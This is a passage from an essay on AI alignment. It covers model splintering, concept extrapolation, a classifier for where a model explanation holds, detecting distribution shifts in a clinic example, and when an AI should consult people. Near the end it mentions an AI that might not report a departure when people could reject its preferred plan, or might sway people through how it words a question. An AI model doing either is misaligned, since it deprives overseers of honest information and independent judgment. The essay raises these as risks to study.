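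The 2024 theorem lets us infer an AI's knowledge from its robustness, so we can apply it to a particular AI only after establishing that the AI is robust to the shifts in question. A long record of success at varied tasks in today's world doesn't establish this robustness.

### Noticing a departure and asking

If nobody can verify an abstraction in advance for every new state, an AI could use one that fits familiar conditions, watch for signs that it no longer applies, and ask people what to do if it finds any. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has written about this problem since 2020. He calls it model splintering, which happens when concepts and goals that made sense in one imperfect model stop making sense as an agent moves to another. He calls the remedy concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept from the narrow setting where people defined it to a wider one.

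Disagreement between readings that used to coincide is a better reason for the AI to ask people than novelty is, because almost every state in a detailed model is new in some respect. In the happiness example, the AI could keep both "wellbeing" and "smiling" as candidates for what people mean. It would carry on while the two agree, and stop when a plan leads to a miserable person who smiles. It would not stop just because the colour of that person's shirt was new. This works only if the right reading is among the candidates, as was also true of the audit of image networks.

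It may also be possible to learn where an abstraction fails. Building on the work of Pîslar and colleagues, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort inputs into those on which an explanation holds under swaps and those on which it doesn't. In one task, the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten statements about who filled what with which drink, then answers a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position. Only 24% of pairs of inputs behaved as predicted, but the hypothesis worked for the first three statements and the last, and failed for the six in between.

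Li and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise the good inputs from the network's internal features. Among the new inputs it accepted, swaps succeeded 98% of the time. An AI with such a classifier could rely on an abstraction where it works and ask for help elsewhere. But the new inputs came from the same distribution as the old ones. The classifier would still have to assign an unfamiliar kind of input to one of the existing groups, and nothing ensures that it would reject that input.

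Monitoring single cases can't detect a change in proportions. When the clinic goes from half type A to 90% type A, every patient is still of a familiar type, so someone has to count how many there are of each. Suppose an observer can recognise the types and compares the new mix with the old one. Each type A patient multiplies the odds in favour of the new mix by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each type B patient multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the mix really has changed, it takes about 13 patients on average for the evidence to reach 100 to 1. For a change from 50% to 55% type A, it takes about 900.

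Someone who can't recognise the types has to wait for the results. If doctors treat nobody, the recovery rate falls from 50% to 10%, and again about 13 patients are enough to notice the drop. By then, about twelve people whom treatment would have cured have failed to recover. If the plan is a single irreversible act, such as putting a drug in a city's water, there is no series of cases to learn from.

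An AI can avoid this delay by predicting a plan's distribution over contexts before it acts, and consulting people if that distribution falls outside the range they have checked. This catches selective enrolment before the first patient arrives. But it relies on the AI's own model being accurate in the new conditions, and on the AI reporting a departure even when people may then reject a plan it rates highly.

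People then have to answer, which is easy for the drugged smile because they already care about wellbeing and only need to hear the facts. But they may have no settled view on whether "recovered" applies to the patient cooled until the illness and all bodily processes stop. Their answers could depend on who asks and how, so an AI that words the question could influence them.

Sometimes the AI can act well without knowing whether cooling counts as recovery. Suppose cooling is worth 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If the patient will otherwise die, which is worth 0 on either reading, cooling is never the worse choice. If an ordinary treatment is worth 0.8 on either reading, a cautious AI can choose that and lose at most 0.2. But if the ordinary treatment is worth only 0.3, the AI could lose as much as 0.7 by choosing it and 0.3 by cooling. The AI then has good reason to ask, but people will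 have to decide what recovery should mean for a patient like this, because the values they already hold don't settle it.
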